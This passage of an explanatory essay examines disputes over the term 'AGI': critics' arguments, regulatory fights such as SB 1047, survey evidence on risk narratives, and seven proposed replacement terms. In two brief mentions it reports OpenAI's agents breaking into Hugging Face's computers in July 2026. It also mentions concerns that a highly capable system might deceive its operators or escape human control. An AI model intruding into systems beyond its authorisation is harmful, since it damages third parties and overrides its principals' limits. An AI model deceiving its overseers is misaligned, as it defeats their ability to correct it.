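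Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. One reason to doubt it is that it covers people who want opposite things. Hanna and Bender contrast the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects superintelligence to bring abundance, with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears it will kill everyone and would go as far as bombing a data centre to prevent it. The two men may share assumptions about how powerful AI will become, but predicting how they would vote on an AI bill would require knowing much more.

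Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. This recommendation doesn't depend on their historical argument, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for specific goals on other grounds.

### Warnings about AGI and demands for regulation

Mitchell told Hendrix that AGI functions as "a narrative for people to prioritize their own interests". If so, people with very different interests have used it. Someone who expects AGI soon may want to build it faster, delay it, put it under government control or prepare for mass unemployment.

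California's SB 1047 shows how talk of AGI can work against AI companies. Fears about very powerful AI led to this 2024 bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI could escape human control. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Six months later, in a submission to the White House, OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of the state rules it wanted protection from.

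AI Now argues that such warnings still help the industry, because people who hear that a product could destroy the world will conclude that it must be impressive, and governments will want to have it before their rivals do. AI Now compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. It says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

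This is possible, and warnings may well attract some investors. But if both promises and warnings count as helping the industry, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. A fair test would measure the effects of warnings on investment and regulation separately. If warnings mainly attract money, investment should rise after prominent ones. If they mainly lead to regulation, there should be more bills like SB 1047 and more spending by companies to defeat them. Both could happen at once, in which case the test would need to compare the size of the two effects.

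Companies can also accept warnings about AGI while opposing regulation. A company that tells investors its technology will transform the world, but tells legislators that state safety rules are an unnecessary burden, needs to explain why such a powerful technology needs so little supervision. The vagueness of the term "AGI" makes it easier to avoid explaining this, because the company can describe a future system when raising money and its current products when asking for lighter rules.

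### Preparing for AGI and dealing with present harms

Some people use the term AGI because they want governments to prepare for it, as Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan did in the conversation that Salvaggio criticised for its shifting definitions. Irving's point about the Bay Area applies here, since a government can start preparing without an exact definition. Officials who wait until everyone agrees that AGI has arrived will be too late to train inspectors or help people who have lost their jobs.

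The critics answer that the preparations depend on what people expect. AI Now objects to the sense it finds in Klein's interview that government must inevitably be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. Someone who expects AI to make most scientific discoveries soon could also argue that science does not need public funding. Such changes would be hard to reverse if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Better testing of AI systems would be useful either way, so officials who are unsure about AGI have good reason to start there.

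Salvaggio and AI Now fear that attention to AGI comes at the expense of people AI already affects. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

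The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of AI risk at a time. They are weaker evidence about politics, because reading a few headlines is different from hearing the same message for years, and legislators may not have time to address every risk that concerns them. The experiments also tested warnings of disaster, whereas Hanna and Bender are at least as troubled by promises of abundance.

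A study of legislators would need to distinguish the share of attention a topic gets from the amount, because the share can fall while the amount rises. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms such as biased hiring software. If interest in AGI grows and the committee then holds ten hearings, five of them about AGI, the share about present harms falls from 100% to 50%, but the number rises from four to five. The 781 state bills that OpenAI complained about suggest that legislators were active when talk of AGI was widespread, but they don't show how many bills there would have been without it.

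Harms that seem distant can also become present. A few years ago, AI agents breaking into another company's computers would have been speculation. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody had to decide whether the agents were AGI before treating the break-in as a security problem.

Governments can also leave hard decisions to a future AI system, an example of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call generality debt. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that people are not organised well enough to stop climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI find a solution. AI Now replies that this leaves out political will, international co-operation and help for people who have lost their homes. An AI might invent a cheaper battery, but governments would still have to agree on who pays for the new power lines, and the data centres would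 produce emissions whether or not AI found a solution.

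## Proposed replacements and the case for keeping the term

Besides answering objections, supporters of the term AGI argue that researchers and governments need a word for broad capability, and a replacement would have to meet that need at least as well.

### What the term is good for

"General" describes a real change in how people build AI. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the writer Robin Sloan points out that engineers trained each earlier landmark system, from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold, for one purpose. They trained language models for a purpose too, but people could use the resulting models for a vast range of others.

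A list of separate skills can miss this breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues note that following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory at once. A system could pass separate tests of ten skills and still fail when it has to combine them, and ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Burnell and colleagues included problem solving and social cognition in their list partly to test such combinations. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that measuring breadth will keep success on hard benchmarks from misleading people, since the models they tested failed many tasks that people find easy. This is a good argument for measuring breadth, but researchers could publish the same ten scores without calling the total AGI.

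Morris and colleagues argue that the concept of AGI helps people plan for risks. Below their Expert level, they expect most harm to come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At the Expert level, more industries could replace their workers, although the system would make fewer mistakes. They expect the most extreme dangers above the Expert level, because a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them. A chess program can't use its skill to mislead its operators about anything other than chess, even if it plays better than they do.

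"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy, or how much a system does without a person in control, separately from ability. Its scale runs from a tool, through a consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A driving school, for instance, would want cars that learners can drive even if self-driving cars were perfect.

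Morris and colleagues thought that fully autonomous agents would probably need AI that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that companies were using autonomous agents before AI reached that level, so governments can't rely on that level as a signal to start planning for autonomy.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that AGI is a sound basis for safety research. She says the concept is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". This is a strong objection to a bare claim that AGI will be dangerous, but a weaker one to the work of Morris and colleagues, who link each danger to a level of skill that testers could measure once they had agreed on the tasks.

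The term also gave a marginal group of researchers a shared aim. Goertzel told Musser that he and others thought the field needed to dream big again after the slump of the 1990s. The group has since built institutions around the name, and its conference had met thirteen times by 2020. The AGI Society still uses the term while accepting that there is no agreed test for AGI, so a community can evidently share an aim without agreeing on how to recognise success.

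But few researchers in 2026 need a special word to find colleagues who want to build broadly capable machines. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI was more useful in the past. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud". The fuzziness mattered less when it seemed that AI might meet the various definitions at about the same time, but today's systems are so uneven in their abilities that they could meet one definition long before another.

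### Seven replacements

Peter Voss, who helped popularise the term, recalls that he and his colleagues would have called an AI an AGI if it could learn to do all the mental work of a competent person reliably. Fortune (2025) asked who decides which humans are competent. The same kind of question applies to the proposed replacements.

| Proposed term or goal | Which tasks | Compared with | Scored by | Conditions | Who decides |
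|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Any human task, plus others with "utility" | Humans, whom it must learn to exceed | Speed of learning | Open | Open |
| Artificial adaptive intelligence | A "diverse" range | Presumably other AI systems | How few settings people must choose | No tuning by people | Open |
| Societies of specialised systems | One field for each system | Experts in that field | Performance relative to energy and cost | Limits on energy and equipment | Whoever deploys them |
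| Powerful AI | Most relevant intellectual fields | Nobel Prize winners | Open | The tools of a remote worker | Open |
| Transformative AI | None specified | Upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution | Size of the change in society | Use in the real world | Economists and historians, afterwards |
| Danger thresholds | One hazard at a time | A chosen level of danger | Pass or fail | Safety tests | Usually the developer |
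| Supporting and benefiting people | None specified | Open | Open | Use in the real world | A wide public, with experts |

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, because they consider checking each skill a "Sisyphean endeavor".

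The paper's abstract sets a lower bar, requiring only that the system exceed humans at anything *important* they can do. Applying this test means deciding what is important, but Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined importance or utility. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and leave the choice to others because they think it makes little difference to their argument.

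Whether value is judged economically or socially can make a large difference to whether a system qualifies as AGI. Translation between two languages with a few hundred speakers each has almost no market value, but many people would agree that it matters. A system that couldn't learn to do it might pass under the economic standard and fail under the social one. The phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem.

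Goldfeder and colleagues object to tying benchmarks to human performance, but their proposed replacement still requires comparison with humans. Testers can't tell whether a system exceeds humans unless they know how well humans do.

"Speed" also needs a unit. Suppose one system masters a task in an hour with 10,000 examples, and another takes ten hours but needs only 20. The first takes less time, but a hospital with 20 recorded cases of a rare disease could use only the second. Chollet's formula is clearer on this point because it counts the experience a system needs.

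Goldfeder and colleagues think their goal favours "world models", which predict how a situation will change, over LLMs, which predict the next word. One of their arguments is that an LLM's errors accumulate. If each of n steps has an independent chance e of going wrong, the chance that every step is right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% and 5,000 steps, that is about 0.7%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the system never detects and corrects a mistake. If that were true, Claude could hardly have helped to produce a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

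Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. He therefore has a stake in the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, much as OpenAI has a stake in AGI, although the paper says the goal doesn't require any particular design.

### Fewer settings or more specialists

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes a stage between narrow and general AI. A system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it needs no "human-specified tunable hyperparameters" and still performs competitively on diverse tasks. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Kriuk estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty such choices, and that no existing system has reduced the number to zero.

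The argument is that larger models cover more tasks but still can't change their own structure. For example, an LLM still tackles a problem as an LLM even when a simple decision tree would solve it better.

Kriuk presents the definition as a matter of counting settings, but it is hard to say what counts as one setting. He includes the choice of a prompt among them, so a user who rewrites a long prompt might have changed one setting or dozens. A company's engineers could also fix two hundred settings before the system is sold, leaving customers none to tune. The terms "diverse" and "competitive" still don't specify the tasks or the comparison group.

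The definition isn't purely behavioural either, because two systems could do identical work and get different scores if one took more effort to set up. That difference matters to engineers, but a government couldn't use it to judge what either system can do. Kriuk also keeps AGI as the next stage, in which systems form their own goals, so the term would still need a definition.

Other researchers would replace the single general model with many small ones. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose "societies" of models that are each expert in one field, with another model to divide the work among them. If a storm disrupted deliveries, a weather model would forecast its path, a logistics model would find the affected shipments, and a legal model would work out who was liable. The models could be small enough to run on phones, which would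 save energy.

Belova and colleagues argue that LLMs reason deeply only in subjects with rigorous structure, such as mathematics and programming, and they want to build similar structure for other subjects. The recent AI proofs are compatible with this view. They count more against the broader complaint that general models are a poor way to achieve deep reasoning, because general models produced the proofs.

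Their aim is "task-relevant sufficiency", meaning expert performance in a field within limits on energy and cost. They express it as choosing the model with the highest value of

P / (E + λC)

where P is performance in the field, E is the energy used over the model's lifetime, C is its cost, and λ sets how much cost counts. Suppose model A gets 90% of answers right and E + λC is 10, while model B gets 30% right and E + λC is 1. A scores 0.9 / 10 = 0.09 and B scores 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, so the formula picks the model that is usually wrong. To match the stated aim, the formula would need a minimum level of performance, and somebody would have to set it.

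Belova and colleagues still find AGI useful as a reference point for breadth. They say that a society of models might have many of AGI's useful properties if it covered "enough domains". That phrase is imprecise in the same way as "most" tasks in Levels of AGI and "almost any" in the common short definition.

### Powerful AI and transformative AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because he considers AGI overhyped, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use everything available to a person working remotely, and able to work on its own for hours, days or weeks.

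Amodei's definition describes the test conditions more clearly than OpenAI's charter does, but "most relevant fields" is no clearer than "most economically valuable work". The comparison with Nobel winners is also hard to apply. The committees reward particular discoveries, often decades later, and they give no prize for mathematics or programming, both of which are on Amodei's list of fields.

Despite the new name, his forecasts are still linked to AGI. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) reports his warning that AI may outperform people at many important tasks within a year or two, then adds that some experts would call such a system AGI.

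"Transformative AI" avoids comparing machines with people. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Morris and colleagues quote an Anthropic mission statement that uses the term. The term usefully focuses on what AI does to people's lives, and a collection of narrow systems could qualify as transformative.

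Whether AI counts as transformative depends on whether people use it, and Morris and colleagues think a definition of AGI should avoid this dependence. Regulation or public distrust could prevent a very capable system from changing much. A transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution may also be hard to date until long after it has begun, as historians' arguments about when that one started show. The term "transformative AI" is useful for thinking about consequences, but it would give poor early warning of them.

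### Thresholds for particular dangers

A government that wants warning of dangerous AI can look for specific abilities instead of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define six kinds of AI besides AGI. Among them, "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a germ that could cause a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on targets such as power grids, and "Recursive AI" could do all the work of developing better AI without human help. They point out that such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so AGI is an unreliable signal for any one of these dangers.

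Anthropic adopted this approach in 2023. According to Morris and colleagues, the company's policy sets AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and ties each level to dangerous capabilities and precautions.

Testers can define a single hazard more easily than all of human ability, but they still have to choose a comparison group. A model that helps a biology student make a dangerous pathogen might offer an experienced virologist nothing new. The company that wants to release the model also often decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Publishing the tests would let outsiders check that decision, but Morris and colleagues warn that malicious people could use them to improve a model's dangerous abilities.

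Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. Burnell and colleagues add that testers need to know what a system tends to do, including how readily it takes risks, as well as what it can do. Nobody can set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of, which is a reason to keep measuring breadth.

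### Who has kept the term and who has dropped it

Google DeepMind has kept the term AGI. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans would mark "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone", and that policymakers need a way to measure progress towards it. The researchers treat the term's vagueness as a reason to build better tests.

AMI Labs avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company does not chase labels, according to yam News' *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). According to an AI-written news summary, Performance Golf's *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026), he avoids "AGI" and "superintelligence" because neither has a useful definition.

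LeCun had given a different reason while he was at Meta. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialised. He preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, pronounced like the French word for "friend". This name avoids LeCun's objection, but LeBrun's still applies because "advanced" is no better defined than "general". yam News also notes that rejecting the term may help AMI Labs present itself as a company that puts science first.

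OpenAI has been less consistent. Gizmodo described the industry as backing away from AGI, and noted that OpenAI had started talking about AI that could do research autonomously instead. Then Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Asked at that briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

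In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The companies would need to measure those steps, and existing AGI scales offer little help. The AGI Score stops at a highly proficient adult, and Morris and colleagues' scale puts every system better than the best human in a single top level.

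### Choosing a term for each use

As a research goal, AGI is at least ambitious and widely understood to involve breadth. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence gives engineers something more specific to improve, how quickly a system learns, and they could work on that without settling what is important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer the goal of supporting and benefiting people. That goal can guide decisions about what to build, but it can't describe how capable a machine is, because a simple program that helps a clinic schedule appointments could serve it well.

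The term AGI works badly in forecasts because people can disagree about whether a system qualifies even after it exists. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to dispute the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. They could similarly still disagree in 2031 about whether a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2030 had come true. Cotra asked for clearer milestones. *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point* similarly recommends specific terms because they make it easier to show that a theory is wrong. A forecaster could predict, for example, the year in which an AI system will first succeed on 80% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

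Whichever term a contract or law uses, it must specify a test and who decides whether the test has been met. Danger thresholds suit safety rules best, provided that someone other than the developer can check the results. "Transformative AI" would be a particularly bad trigger for precautions, because the transformation would already be under way when they began. Payments may not need to depend on an AI milestone. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced theirs with a date and a spending limit.

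The term's main advantage in public debate is that it gets attention. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) grants that calling a system AGI makes people "sit up and listen", but recommends talking about different types of AI and what each could and couldn't do. The attention may also come mostly from people who already follow AI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that only about 10% of the public seemed to know what the letters stand for, compared with 70% of people at the biggest AI conference. Most people understand the term DNA without being able to spell it out, but they agree on what DNA is, which isn't true of AGI. A journalist who means "AI that can do most office jobs" would do better to write that than "AGI".
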